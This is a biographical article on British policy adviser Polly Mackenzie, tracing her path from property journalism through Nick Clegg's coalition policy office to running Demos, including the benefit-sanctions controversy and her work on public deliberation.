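# Polly Mackenzie: a career from Liberal Democrat policy adviser to chief executive of Demos and after

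## From property journalism to the Coalition Agreement, 2002–2010

Polly Mackenzie (born 1980) is a British policy adviser and former journalist. She was director of policy to Nick Clegg, the Liberal Democrat leader, while he was deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015, and she ran the cross-party think tank Demos from January 2018 to 2022. Before entering government, she reported on commercial property and then worked for the Liberal Democrats in opposition. After leaving government, she set up the operations of the Women's Equality Party and was founding director of the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a charity, from 2016 until she moved to Demos. She was Chief Social Purpose Officer at University of the Arts London from July 2022 to 2025 and now runs Zinc Innovation Partners.

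Under Clegg she was a special adviser, a political appointee who advises a UK minister. The state pays special advisers as temporary civil servants but exempts them from the civil service's impartiality rule, so unlike permanent officials they can help a minister with party politics as well as policy. Most people know special advisers from television. Wilkes (2014), in *The Unelected Lynchpin*, recalls the adviser in *Yes Minister* who has to fight for a desk near his minister and the raging enforcer of *The Thick of It*, and accepts that each portrait probably fits some advisers some of the time.

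A think tank researches public policy and tries to influence it, but has no power to enact what it recommends. In *Discussing democracy*, Mackenzie defended think tanks to Simms by arguing that politicians are short of time and freedom, while a think tank has time to consider where the country is going.

The Liberal Democrats, who employed Mackenzie from 2004, were the third party in a system that favours two. Each British constituency elects the one candidate with the most votes, so a party whose support is spread evenly across the country can win millions of votes but few seats. The Liberals, their predecessors, won 397 seats in 1906. The party then split during the First World War, its independent wing fell to 36 seats in 1918, and Labour took over as the Conservatives' main opponent. Clegg (2009) retold this history in *The Liberal Moment* because he hoped the Liberal Democrats would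 replace Labour in turn. The modern party was formed in 1988, when the Liberals merged with the Social Democratic Party, a breakaway from Labour. No Liberal or Liberal Democrat had served as a minister at Westminster since 1945, so the party's policy writers in 2004 had little reason to expect that civil servants would ever carry out their proposals.

### Property Week

Mackenzie graduated from Cambridge in 2002, and her first attempt to become a journalist failed. In *How I learned the Tories weren’t evil*, an UnHerd essay on her political education, she describes an interview that year for a graduate traineeship at Reuters. The interviewer asked her to name a news story from the last few months and she could not think of one, though the Queen Mother had died that year. She had considered herself "Not a Tory" since childhood but, by her own account, paid almost no attention to politics.

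She found work at *Property Week*, a trade magazine for the commercial property industry. Her early stories, listed on the last pages of Property Week's *All articles by Polly Mackenzie*, date from the first months of 2003. Most are short pieces of company news, such as a £160m bid for the department store chain Allders and an 86 per cent fall in profits at the property services firm DTZ. A few cover policy, including warnings that London's planning strategy might collapse without the Crossrail railway and that the Chancellor might raise stamp duty.

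By the autumn of 2004 she was writing much more about policy. The latest pieces on Property Week's *Polly Mackenzie* page include a feature on a new business rates system that left retailers with a £4.5bn bill, and a news story on government hints that developers would have to pay for infrastructure through a tax. Her beat also included warehouses, and another piece reports on a sewage treatment works that had won an award from industrial property agents. In the UnHerd essay she says that she never got the hang of covering deals, the magazine's staple, but loved explaining policy because it let her see how rules and incentives change a whole system or make it fail. Property tax is a good subject for learning this, because landlords and developers rearrange their affairs around a levy, often before it takes effect.

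### Working for a party in opposition

Mackenzie says she came to politics "through policy". In 2004 she became an adviser on housing and local government to Edward Davey, a Liberal Democrat MP who later led the party. The biographies agree on the year, but she was still filing for *Property Week* from a conference in New York after George W. Bush's re-election that November, so she must have changed jobs at the very end of 2004.

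Mackenzie told Simms that she went into politics "temporarily", as a way of moving from business journalism to political journalism, but found that she valued taking action over writing about it. The UnHerd essay gives a more emotional account. She went to a party conference in Harrogate, stayed up until three in the morning, and felt that she belonged. She compares it to falling in love, and blames *The West Wing* for much of it. The two accounts are broadly compatible. She took the job because of an interest in policy and a career plan, and was still there when the party entered government because she was attached to the party and the work.

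She began working for Clegg in 2006, a year after he entered the Commons, and stayed until 2015, according to her biography at Shift, whose board she has chaired. Money and Mental Health's *Polly Mackenzie* page adds that she helped to run his leadership campaign, which he won in December 2007, and coordinated policy throughout his time as leader. Mace Magazine's *Polly Mackenzie* profile lists her as his speechwriter from 2007 to 2009, and Stone (2015), in *Nick Clegg’s speeches also borrowed lines from same source as Jeremy Corbyn*, calls her his former chief speechwriter. These descriptions probably refer to one job. The Institute for Government's *In Defence of SpAds* (2014) likens a senior opposition politician's office to a micro-business, and in an office that small the person who settles the policy may well write the speech too. She told Stone that she had occasionally used material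 sent in by Richard Heller, whose lines also appeared in Jeremy Corbyn's first conference speech as Labour leader.

Clegg's pamphlet *The Liberal Moment*, which Demos published in September 2009, is the best evidence of how much he relied on Mackenzie. In the acknowledgements he thanks the party's policy unit for detailed input, three named readers for comments and, "above all", Mackenzie, "without whom this pamphlet would not have been possible". He does not say whether she drafted it, did research or simply got it finished, but the pamphlet sets out the programme she was coordinating. Its central claim is that liberals want to disperse power, down to individuals and communities and up to international institutions, whereas Labour hoards it at the centre. Clegg uses this claim to argue for a fairer tax system, stronger civil liberties, the break-up of monopolistic banks and devolved public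 services.

He was just as critical of the Conservatives, with whom he entered government eight months later. He called them "ideologically barren" and thought the phrase "progressive conservatism" a contradiction in terms.

### The election and the five days

Britain voted on 6 May 2010. The Conservatives won 306 seats, Labour 258, the Liberal Democrats 57 and others 29, according to the Political and Constitutional Reform Committee's *Lessons from the process of Government formation after the 2010 General Election* (2011). A majority in the 650-seat House of Commons takes 326. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had 363 seats between them, while a government of Labour and the Liberal Democrats would have had 315 and needed support from smaller parties on every contested vote.

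Hardly anyone had expected a Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition. *United We Stand* (Paun, 2010) cites a Liberal Democrat insider who had concluded in March that his party would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to join one. Most commentators predicted a short-lived minority Conservative government. On 7 May David Cameron, the Conservative leader, publicly offered Clegg talks and said that he wanted a stable majority. Clegg had promised during the campaign to speak first to whichever party won the most votes and seats, which was the Conservatives. His negotiators also talked to Labour, and on 10 May they tabled a paper in those talks called *Recovery and Renewal*, which Eaton published six months later in *Revealed* (2010).

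*A coalition is born* (Howarth, 2014), a review of two books on the coalition talks, compares the offers Labour and the Conservatives made to the Liberal Democrats. Howarth thinks Labour's offer was better on constitutional reform, but the Conservatives' was better on tax. The Conservatives offered early moves towards a £10,000 personal allowance (the amount a person can earn before paying income tax), funded by increases in capital gains tax, while Labour offered only a review. He also thinks the Conservatives had the better offer on the pupil premium, extra money for schools based on how many pupils they took from low-income homes, because Labour insisted on telling schools how to spend it.

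Oliver Letwin, one of the Conservative negotiators, told the Political and Constitutional Reform Committee in October 2010 how the talks had worked. Neither party leader was in the room. The teams dealt only with the hardest issues, went back to their leaders and colleagues, and returned with whatever flexibility they had obtained. Letwin had read the Liberal Democrats' policy documents closely beforehand and thought he knew what the sticking points would be. He had also drafted a fallback agreement under which the Liberal Democrats would support a Conservative government in key votes without joining it. He thought five days was about right for the talks and three would have been too few.

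The negotiators did not always know what was happening elsewhere. Cameron told his MPs that Labour was likely to offer the alternative vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates, without holding a referendum first. Andrew Adonis, who negotiated for Labour, later told the committee that the Liberal Democrats had asked for this and Labour had refused. Letwin conceded that the distinction between asking and offering may have been lost by the time the news reached the Conservatives, who agreed to a referendum. On 11 May Gordon Brown resigned as prime minister before the Liberal Democrats had finished consulting. Stephen Williams, one of their MPs, recalled that he and a large part of the parliamentary party were in a Pizza Express when they heard that Cameron was on his way to the palace, and that they had not yet met to consider the final documents.

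### Two documents

The two parties settled the policy programme known as the Coalition Agreement in two stages that month. They reached a first agreement on 11 May. At Cameron and Clegg's *Prime Minister and Deputy Prime Minister press conference* (2010) the next day, Cameron said that both parties had given it their full backing. Federal Union's *The programme for government* describes that first text as hurried and meant to show that the parties had enough in common to govern together. The full programme, *The Coalition: our programme for government*, followed on 20 May, with nearly 16,000 words over 36 pages. The Cabinet Office's *The Coalition documentation* (2010) page includes both the full programme and a separate agreement for stability and reform, which set out how the partners would work together.

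Letwin explains in the Institute for Government's *Ministers reflect Oliver Letwin* (2016) why the second text had to be so much longer. A single-party government can leave a good deal unwritten, but two parties that had just fought an election against each other wanted it written down. The programme became a kind of contract that neither could change without the other's consent. Paun reports that officials told the heads of government departments to treat it as replacing both manifestos. No voter had seen it before the election, and the Commons committee concluded that the government could not claim a manifesto's mandate for it.

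The Liberal Democrats seemed to have done well out of the coalition's programme. Robert Hazell and Ben Yong of University College London calculated for the Constitution Unit's *Inside Story* (2011) that 75 per cent of the Liberal Democrats' manifesto commitments went into it, against 60 per cent of the Conservatives'. Lib Dem Voice, a website for party members, later wrote that the figure had comforted many of them through two difficult years. The figure should be treated with some caution, because the count gives a minor pledge the same weight as a major one, and the programme's last page put deficit reduction ahead of every other measure. By Paun's tally, the parties also sent about 35 questions to reviews or commissions, and they agreed in advance that they could differ on university finance.

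### Mackenzie's part

According to Shift's biography, Mackenzie helped to write the 2010 Coalition Agreement. In the Institute for Government's *Nick Clegg* (2018) interview, Clegg says that months before the election he quietly set up a group to prepare for a hung parliament, and he names four MPs: Andrew Stunell, David Laws, Danny Alexander and Chris Huhne. He mentions Mackenzie only later, as co-author of a paper on how coalitions should work.

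Letwin's account clears up most of this. He separates the first four or five days of talks from what he calls a much more detailed round afterwards, in which he says five people put the full programme together. They were Letwin and Alexander, who had each been in charge of their party's manifesto, and three advisers: Steve Hilton and James O'Shaughnessy for the Conservatives, and Mackenzie for the Liberal Democrats. Letwin says they had to combine the two parties' policies and include whatever the first agreement had already settled.

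Letwin's account is good evidence because he was there, came from the other party, and had no reason six years later to inflate the role of a Liberal Democrat adviser. It also fits with what Clegg says, since Clegg was describing preparation for the negotiations and Letwin the drafting that followed. The claim in her biography therefore stands if "Coalition Agreement" means the document of 20 May. Letwin does not say which of the five wrote which parts, so his account does not show how much of the wording was hers, and she should not be credited with a particular policy just because it appears there. But she was the only Liberal Democrat adviser he names, and she had spent the previous years coordinating the policies that Alexander now had to defend line by line.

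Mackenzie recalls that on the last night of the talks, the Treasury rang one of her colleagues to discuss preventing tax avoidance ahead of the capital gains tax rise in the Conservative offer. The tax falls on the profit from selling an asset, such as shares or a second home. Owners choose when to sell, so if they learn that the rate is about to rise, they have good reason to sell first. The government would then lose money it needed for the higher income tax allowance. As a former reporter on property tax, Mackenzie would have seen the problem at once, but for more than five years she had worked on policies that no official had to put into practice.

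## Directing policy for the Deputy Prime Minister, 2010–2015

From May 2010 Mackenzie had officials to carry out her party's policies, but its coalition partner could block them. Clegg told the Institute for Government that this was "a very brutal symmetry", because the government could do nothing unless both parties agreed. Whitehall's habits suit a single leader, and Clegg thinks officials had prepared for the coalition negotiations but hardly at all for governing afterwards. He admits that he had not either. He and his staff had to work out how the two parties would make decisions together while they were already in government.

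### How a proposal became policy

A proposal usually began in a department, and most departments had a Conservative secretary of state. The minister then had to start a write-round, the Whitehall procedure for getting other ministers' written consent before a proposal becomes government policy. This was probably the most useful stage for the Liberal Democrats. With five cabinet ministers, they could not follow every proposal while officials were drafting it, but Clegg's office could read the letters as they came round. He told the Institute for Government that it used them "to block stuff, to change stuff". Civil servants were happy to help because they wanted formal process back after years of informal decisions under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. Clegg wanted it too, because he could see more of ministers' business when they followed procedure strictly.

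A write-round works only if ministers send their proposals to colleagues. According to Clegg, Michael Gove and Chris Grayling were among the ministers who, towards the end of the parliament, stopped doing this or stayed away from the committees where colleagues might have challenged them.

Contested domestic proposals went to the Home Affairs Committee, a cabinet committee that Clegg chaired and remembers fondly. It dealt with issues including social care, knife crime and the school curriculum, and he often refereed arguments between Conservatives. Special advisers and civil servants both supplied papers for its meetings, so an adviser's briefing could shape the discussion before it began. Clegg thinks the process worked well for about two and a half years and then deteriorated. The full cabinet mattered much less, and he could recall only a handful of times when a discussion there had significantly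 changed a policy.

Disputes that ministers could not settle went to Clegg and Cameron, who met every Monday in what Whitehall called the "bilat" and usually spoke by phone on Sunday night and again in midweek. They already knew that they disagreed on most of what reached them, which Clegg says made their discussions calmer. They could also link one issue to another. After the Conservatives dropped reform of the House of Lords, Clegg vetoed the redrawing of constituency boundaries, which Cameron had hoped would win him a majority. Clegg says this was one of the few times Cameron really lost his temper with him.

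The quad settled the coalition's main tax and spending decisions. Its members were Cameron, Clegg, the chancellor George Osborne and his Liberal Democrat deputy at the Treasury, Danny Alexander. They met for weeks or months before each Budget, often with only a couple of other people in the room. Before the 2012 Budget, Osborne wanted to cut the top rate of income tax to 40 per cent. Clegg replied, at a supper meeting in Cameron's flat, that in that case there would be no Budget. They agreed on a delayed cut to 45 per cent, and in return the Liberal Democrats got a large rise in the personal allowance.

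That trade also shows how a junior partner can concede more than it needs to. Osborne used to say that the Liberal Democrats would have to give something up if they wanted the allowance to rise, although Clegg was sure that Osborne wanted it too and would claim the credit. The Conservatives later put the policy on a banner at their conference.

Blocking policies was easier, because it needed only one refusal. When the Treasury asked for £13bn of extra cuts to keep to its deficit timetable, Clegg said no. Clegg (2025), in *IfG remarks 20th May 2025*, says the government took an extra year to halve the deficit instead. These are his own stories and, as he admits, they flatter him, but historians support him on welfare. Sloman, Willott and Marsh (2016) credit him with vetoing a plan to take housing benefit from people under 25 and another to limit child benefit to two children.

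The policy machinery gave the Liberal Democrats less protection when the proposal came from one of their own. The plan to triple university tuition fees came from the business department, under the Liberal Democrat Vince Cable, and Clegg concedes he would have fought it much harder had a Conservative suggested it.

### Mackenzie's place in it

The first official list of the coalition's advisers, *Special advisers in post at 10 June 2010* (2010), places Mackenzie under the Prime Minister, in pay band 3, on £80,000. Mark Pack's *The Liberal Democrat special advisers* explains that Clegg had appointed her, but she worked from 10 Downing Street, along with Lena Pietsch, Sean Kemp and Tim Colbourne. *Special advisers in post at 25 October 2013* (2013) and *Special advisers in post 30 November 2014* (2014) instead place her among the Deputy Prime Minister's advisers in No. 10, still on £80,000.

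None of these lists gives Mackenzie a job title, so they cannot show when she became director of policy. When asked in a parliamentary question to list the policy area of each of Cameron's and Clegg's advisers along with their names and salaries, the government promised only an updated list (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*). Her University of the Arts London biography and the note on her in Clegg's interview both give the title for the whole of 2010–2015, but both date from after the government left office. In her UnHerd essay she calls herself Clegg's "senior policy adviser". There is little doubt that she held the title of director of policy, though she may not have held it from the first day.

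She shared an office with Steve Hilton, the Cameron adviser who had worked on the coalition's programme with her. In the essay she recalls him introducing her to a specialist on police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who would oversee local police forces. Hilton had taught this man to ignore all opponents of the idea as establishment bores, but now told him that she was the exception and he could listen to her. She tells the story to show that the two sides mostly heard each other out, and she thinks they governed better for it. The government still introduced the commissioners, which she could argue against but only Clegg could veto.

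Clegg's memory of the same period is bleaker. He told the Institute for Government that he spent far too long in the first months trying to make do with a small, nimble team, and that failing to enlarge it sooner was "a big mistake". He was short of sleep and worked through boxes of some 300 papers a night. His complaint about staff numbers does not conflict with her account of how colleagues treated each other. A desk beside Hilton's probably helped, because an adviser who hears of a proposal early has more time to object, but it could not make up for the whole shortage. Clegg says his whole team "dropped the ball a bit" on justice, where relations with the Conservative minister had begun so well that nobody was watching closely, and they realised far too late what the changes to legal aid would do.

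In June 2010, Clegg had eight special advisers, counting four whom the official list placed under Cameron and one who had yet to start. By November 2014 he had twenty. Six were "departmental advisers", most of whom covered two or three departments each. The Institute for Government had made the case for such appointments. Under the coalition's official rulebook, both leaders were to have a "full and contemporaneous overview of the business of government", but the Liberal Democrats had no minister in some departments, and Clegg had chosen not to run a large department himself. His civil service support grew too. Liberal Democrat Voice reported that Chris Wormald, a senior Cabinet Office official, had been appointed to head Clegg's office and that a small policy unit was planned there. Clegg thinks that things only changed once he had officials such as Philip Rycroft, a later head of the office,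 who could push back when Clegg disliked where a decision was heading.

It is harder to say which policies were Mackenzie's. Clegg's 2025 speech lists free school meals for all infants, the pupil premium, pensions reform and same-sex marriage among the government's achievements. As director of policy she presumably dealt with many of these, but she did not necessarily originate them. Clegg tends to credit particular reforms to ministers, such as Steve Webb for pensions, and Chris Huhne and Ed Davey for energy. He names Mackenzie in connection with running the coalition.

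### A paper on the rules

Clegg asked Mackenzie and Rycroft to write a paper setting out "the rules of the game" in a coalition because, he said, Whitehall had none. The official rulebook promised that both leaders would see everything, but that promise did not settle how many staff the second leader needed or what happened when a minister skipped a write-round. Clegg had lost much of his first year to practical questions of that kind. Mackenzie and Rycroft were well suited to the task because he knew the civil service and she knew the bargaining.

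Clegg does not say when they wrote it or whether anyone published it. In 2018 he hoped it might "come into its own" in years to come, which suggests it had not yet had many readers. He also complained that the civil service seemed uninterested in doing such work itself.

Before the 2015 election, many people expected a second coalition, and the paper may have been part of the preparations for one. Clegg had come to regret having no visible base of his own. Downing Street staff never let him make announcements from the steps of No. 10, and he sat beside Cameron at Prime Minister's Questions without realising that it made him look weak. His team therefore proposed that he move into 9 Downing Street, which had its own door and steps. Mackenzie and some officials checked whether the building was available and how much space it had.

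### Plastic bags and benefit sanctions

In April 2018, while running Demos, Mackenzie celebrated the 5p charge on plastic bags and said on Twitter that the Liberal Democrats had obtained it in coalition by agreeing to tighter benefit sanctions.

Clegg announced the plastic bag charge in September 2013, in the press release *Plastic bag charge set to benefit the environment* (2013). From autumn 2015, shops in England would have to charge 5p for each single-use carrier bag, unless the business had fewer than 250 employees. Supermarkets in England had handed out more than seven billion such bags the year before the announcement, and similar charges in Ireland, Wales and Switzerland had cut the number by 80 per cent. The idea did not start with Mackenzie. Parminter, in *Baroness Kate Parminter writes*, says she had campaigned on the issue since entering the House of Lords as a Liberal Democrat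 in 2010. According to Liberal Democrat Voice's *Lib Dem success*, some Conservative ministers hated the charge, but use of thin plastic bags fell by 83 per cent in its first six months.

A benefit sanction stops or cuts payments to a claimant who breaks a condition, such as attending a jobcentre appointment. The government had brought in a much tougher system in 2012. In *Why benefit sanctions are both ineffective and harmful*, Wright, Johnsen and Scullion call it the harshest in the history of British social security and report that in 2012–13 more people received a sanction than a fine in the criminal courts. They conclude that sanctions push people further into poverty and do not help them into work.

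Sanctions were available as a bargaining chip because the Liberal Democrats had a ready-made environmental policy to ask for and much less of a position on benefits to defend. Sloman and his co-authors point out that the party's 2010 manifesto contained almost nothing about benefits for people of working age, so Iain Duncan Smith, the Conservative work and pensions secretary, could set the agenda.

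The tweets caused an outcry. Shafthauer (2018), in *A coalition Lib Dem just explained how they used benefit claimants*, collected angry replies for the left-wing site The Canary and reported that Mackenzie admitted to having been "flippant". In a tweet that a reader of Liberal Democrat Voice later copied out, she also said in her defence that the party had agreed to the change "only if it could be done without changing the law". Its legal advice was that this was impossible, "which we didn't reveal". On this account, the Liberal Democrats expected to give up nothing, because they believed their promise to the Conservatives could not be kept.

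Lindsay, who edits Liberal Democrat Voice, was not persuaded. In *A mistake from the Coalition years that we must never repeat*, she still thought the party had been right to enter government, but argued that the commitment in its constitution's preamble that "none shall be enslaved by poverty, ignorance or conformity" should have ruled the proposal out at once. She doubted that the people making such deals had any idea what it was like to be without money for food or rent. She said that in future they should ask organisations that work with people in poverty, and asked them not to boast about such deals on Twitter.

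One reader who replied to Lindsay took nearly the opposite view, that the coalition should have made more deals this way. The reader argued that if each party had said openly what it was getting and what it was allowing in exchange, voters could have seen which policies were really Liberal Democrat ones. The same reader was embarrassed by the party's support for sanctions. The argument for open trades is reasonable, and Clegg's trouble over the tax allowance supports it, but it does little to defend Mackenzie's bargain, because voters heard about the bargain only years later and the Conservatives had not heard the legal advice at all.

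The dates fit her story better than Lindsay's reading of it. Lindsay took the party to have accepted the whole sanctions regime in return for a bag charge. But that regime began in 2012, the year before Clegg's announcement, and plainly had legal force, so a change that still needed new law must have been a further tightening. The government was also not obliged to introduce the charge. Defra's *Tuesday 16 January* (2018), a correction from the environment department, points out that the European Union proposed measures on bags only in November 2013 and let countries decide whether to charge. The Conservatives therefore had a real concession to offer. They also kept their side of the deal after they began governing alone. The charge took effect on 5 October 2015, according to Snopes' *False Bag Attack*.

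All this makes the bargain plausible but doesn't prove that it happened as she described. Neither Shafthauer nor Lindsay identifies the rule that the Conservatives wanted to tighten, so it is difficult to check whether the change failed. The defence is flawed even if every detail is right, because lawyers can be wrong, as another of Lindsay's readers pointed out, and benefit claimants would have suffered from the mistake. The party also took a risk, because Clegg and Cameron had to strike new bargains every week, and a partner who discovers that a concession was worthless will want more in the next bargain.

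### The 2015 defeat

The Liberal Democrats fell from 57 MPs to eight at the general election of May 2015. In UnHerd, Mackenzie describes the next morning at party headquarters, where people had stayed because they could not face going home. Paddy Ashdown, a former leader, stood on a chair and asked in a cracking voice, "Why would anyone compromise in the national interest ever again?"

She took from this that politics is about feelings more than facts. She had believed that decent government and reasonable compromise would win people over, but decided that the public preferred intransigence. Clegg partly agrees. He says that his party's largest fall in support came immediately after the coalition formed, and was steeper than the one over tuition fees. If so, many voters left before they could have judged the government on its results, and better bargaining in the quad would not have kept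 them. But he also blames himself for reciting achievements when he needed a story about where the country was going. That lesson is more practical than hers and leaves more room for a future coalition to do better.

Mackenzie continued to support compromise as a way to govern. She had believed since childhood that Conservatives were a force for evil, but working beside them every day changed her mind, and she now counts many of them as friends. She thinks every party is wrong about some things and right about others, as she is, and that politics needs more humility. She calls herself a "political apostate", and admits she misses being partisan because it was so comfortable to be right all the time.

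## From a mental health charity to Demos, 2015–2022

After the election defeat of May 2015, Mackenzie went to work for the Women's Equality Party, which was new that year. Accounts of her role differ. Her University of the Arts London biography, her Shift biography and the notes to a podcast by the campaign group Compass all credit her with establishing the party's operations, while Kris Yotam's wiki calls her a founding director. Both may be right. The first three are worded so similarly that they probably share a source, and none says she led the party or wrote its policies. The university's biography calls her a "founding CEO" only in connection with her next job.

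### Money and mental health

Martin Lewis, the journalist who founded the consumer website MoneySavingExpert, invited Mackenzie to set up the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute. He funded it, and she ran it from 2016.

The institute works on how debt and mental illness can each lead to the other. People in debt may lose sleep and become anxious or depressed. People who are already unwell may lose earnings, leave bills unopened or spend money they do not have, and so fall into debt. A doctor who treats only the illness, or an adviser who deals only with the debt, leaves the other problem unresolved.

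The Health Foundation counts *Money on Your Mind* (2016) among her popular publications. In May 2017 she wrote a post for Money and Mental Health's blog asking whether Facebook was tipping off advertisers about people's mental health. She was therefore already thinking about targeted advertising before she joined Demos, which studied it.

Mackenzie told Simms in 2019 that she had learned far more from dealing directly with people at the institute than from "looking down on services from above". Think tanks call this first-hand knowledge of a problem or service "lived experience". Her main example was Universal Credit, the coalition's merged benefit for people on low incomes. She thought it would obviously work much better if its designers had understood claimants' lives. As Clegg's director of policy, she had been in a position to say so earlier, and Lindsay had made much the same complaint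 against her in the 2018 dispute over benefit sanctions.

She applied the lesson to university tuition fees too. She considered them great policy economically but a political disaster, because young people feel burdened by the idea of £50,000 of debt. This example differs somewhat from Universal Credit, where claimants know things that officials may not, such as which rules they cannot follow in practice. Students' dislike of debt doesn't show that the economists are wrong about fees, only that a sound policy may not last if the people paying for it hate it.

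### A different promise to every voter

Mackenzie became chief executive of Demos in January 2018. Geoff Mulgan and Martin Jacques, a former editor of *Marxism Today*, had founded the think tank in 1993, when they thought voters were losing interest in politics and institutions could not keep up with social change. Demos was close to Labour before the 1997 election but calls itself cross-party, and David Cameron launched one of its inquiries in 2010. When Mackenzie took over, Demos was a charity that worked with government departments and public agencies and had run a research centre on social media since 2012.

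Brexit was taking up most of Westminster's attention. Mackenzie told Simms that she was leaving it to others, but the 2016 referendum is the main example in her account of why voters had lost faith in politics.

She argued that online advertising now lets campaigners send different messages to different people, so in the referendum they could offer each voter whatever Brexit that voter wanted. No government could deliver all these versions, because a country leaves the European Union on one set of terms. Voters, unlike shoppers, get what the country decides collectively, she said, and for most people that is a compromise. Voters who expected their own version feel let down and punish politicians as they would a brand that promised too much.

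After five years in a coalition, she had good reason to believe the part about compromise, but the part about digital targeting is less well supported. The Liberal Democrats made their best-known broken promise, to oppose higher tuition fees, to the whole country at once. Politicians also told different audiences different things long before Facebook. Targeting adds secrecy, because voters can't see what a campaign has promised their neighbours.

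Demos had examined campaigns' use of data and digital advertising in a paper for the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. In *The Future of Political Campaigning*, Bartlett, Smith and Acton (2018) drew mainly on academic papers, industry reports and company material. They report that digital advertising accounted for around 23 per cent of campaign spending in 2015, most of it on Facebook. In the 2017 election, Labour used an in-house tool that combined Facebook information with its own voter data so that activists could send local messages to people they might persuade. Donald Trump's digital campaign manager claimed to have tested 50,000 to 60,000 variations of an advert a day.

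All this shows that campaigns can divide voters into very small groups, but not that the messages work. Bartlett and his co-authors knew of very little evidence that targeting people by personality changes their political choices. They feared that targeting would reduce trust in government, but they didn't test this. That step in Mackenzie's argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on her reading of the referendum.

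### Political advertising and Facebook

The regulator, the ICO, attached the Demos paper to *Democracy disrupted* (2018), its report on voter targeting. Bartlett and colleagues expected parties to be running thousands, perhaps millions, of automatically adjusted messages within a few years. They advised regulators to consider how to store and share these messages so that people could check them. Simms describes the paper as concluding that political advertising needs more effective regulation, which is broader than what it advised.

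Mackenzie wanted to go further. She pointed out that an advert claiming a herbal treatment cures cancer can be taken down because it is demonstrably untrue, but that no such mechanism exists for political adverts. An archive would let journalists catch a party making contradictory promises and leave the judgement to voters, whereas a truth test would need someone to rule on each claim, and many campaign claims are forecasts that nobody can check before polling day. Mackenzie accepted that truth is more subjective in politics than it is for consumer goods, which is the main difficulty with her proposal.

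The paper also warned that automated systems might aim adverts at people who are extremely depressed or anxious, which was close to the worry in her 2017 blog post. She thought social media was harming politics in other ways too. People share extreme statements more readily, so posting one brings a small reward and a reason to post another. People could also send death threats directly to politicians, when previously they might only have voiced them in the pub.

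Clegg had joined Facebook as its head of global affairs and communications. Mackenzie thought the company had made the right choice, and that he could make a huge difference if it "really does change in the ways it should". She reasoned that people increasingly ask large technology companies to take decisions that once belonged to nation states, so it makes sense for those companies to hire people who have helped to lead a country. That is a fair case for his experience, though she was hardly a neutral judge. Experience of government also does not make a company answerable to voters. Bartlett and his co-authors had listed the growing dominance of Facebook and Google in online advertising among their main concerns.

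### The case for deliberation

Mackenzie's remedy for broken promises was deliberation, in which members of the public meet to hear evidence, weigh trade-offs and agree on a recommendation. In a referendum, people vote yes or no on something complicated without having to say what they would give up. People who deliberate have to face the compromise before they decide, so it should come as less of a shock afterwards.

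She thought politicians resisted this because both left and right took a dark view of human nature. Some centrists, she said, believed ordinary people were bigots who needed to be told what was good for them, while populists thought people had terrible instincts and pandered to them. She admitted to exaggerating for effect. At Demos she had found that people could cope with complicated decisions if somebody took them through the issues patiently. She still wanted experts involved, but thought people would resent a "best system" that experts had designed without them.

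Her example was the citizens' assembly on social care that the MP Sarah Wollaston convened in 2018. Mackenzie did not think its recommendations were the most progressive available, but she thought the way the members had reached them gave them some legitimacy. Backing deliberation only when it produced policies she liked would have made it another way of campaigning for them.

One difficulty is that an assembly seats only a few dozen people. They may accept a compromise because they argued their way to it, but to the millions of voters who took no part, it is another decision made without them. Ainsley, writing for *The Political Quarterly*, favours policy based on public attitudes but says it must close a gap in participation, so that people who might otherwise be excluded take part as equals. She also warns that without a framework of positive values, weak leaders may bend to public opinion.

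Governments can also ignore the result. In *How to reverse the democratic doom loop and start a hope loop*, Levin describes a participant called George, who asked who was really going to listen and called the event "just a tick-box exercise". Levin runs deliberative projects for Demos, so her verdict carries some weight. She writes that these methods, after more than 20 years of use in Britain, have failed to improve policy and rebuild trust as promised. She blames the way the political system has adopted them, not the methods themselves. She may well be right, but Mackenzie was recommending deliberation to that same system. An assembly that ministers ignore could even add to the distrust, because it would be another broken promise.

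### Optimism, nostalgia and Manchester

Demos also tried to find out what people in Britain already agreed on. For the first wave of its Optimism Project, it worked with the polling company Opinium to survey more than 2,000 UK adults. People were more optimistic about their local area than about the country. They most valued Britain's free healthcare, education and heritage, and diversity also ranked highly. Political disagreement depressed them most, and 76 per cent wanted politicians of different parties to collaborate more to solve problems.

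This was welcome news for Mackenzie, who had spent five years collaborating with political opponents, but it is easy to support collaboration when the question doesn't mention what your own side would have to concede. Many Liberal Democrat voters left the party when it did collaborate.

Other Demos research at the time looked at nostalgia. Vince Cable had said that some Brexit supporters were nostalgic for a time when faces were white. Mackenzie agreed with his critics. She thought people missed the time itself, and that most faces then happened to be white. They told Demos about working men's clubs and neighbours sharing eggs, which she took as a wish for place and belonging.

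She wanted institutions to change radically without being smashed, and coined the word "iconoplastic" for this. One example was her proposal to move parliament to Manchester, which she argued would reduce the distance that people elsewhere feel from London and give politics and the economy a chance to start again. She answered the objection that parliament has always been in Westminster by saying that Britain had had proper democracy for less than a hundred years. A move would bring jobs and attention to Manchester, but it is less clear that it would help someone in Cornwall, who would be further from parliament.

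### Renew Normal

During the pandemic, Mackenzie consulted the public on a much larger scale. She convened Renew Normal, a "People's Commission" on life after Covid-19, which Demos launched in May 2020. It aimed to involve up to one million people, according to Power to Change's *People’s Commission on life after Covid-19 launched* (2020). About 50,000 eventually contributed.

The 13 commissioners included Martin Lewis, the former Conservative education secretary Nicky Morgan and the trade union leader Mike Clancy. Also on the commission were Nick Timothy, who had advised a Conservative prime minister, and Stewart Wood, who had advised a Labour leader of the opposition, so any policy that all the commissioners could support had some chance of being accepted by either party.

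Demos described the project's methods in the final report, *Build Back Stronger* (2021). An open survey in May and June 2020 collected stories about lockdown from nearly 12,000 people. A nationally representative poll of more than 10,000 people in September found that the poorer people were, the worse their experience had been. Staff then chose eight issues on which opinion seemed to have shifted most, including low pay, remote working, misinformation and green space, and consulted the public and experts on each.

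Demos ran these consultations on Polis, an online survey tool developed in the United States and first used in Taiwan. Respondents vote on statements and can add their own for others to vote on. The software sorts respondents into two groups that disagree with each other as much as possible, and the researchers then look for statements that both groups support. On trade, for example, 91 per cent of one group thought that, as a point of principle, Britain should not rely on other countries, compared with 28 per cent of the other. But about 90 per cent of each group wanted to keep out goods made by exploited workers.

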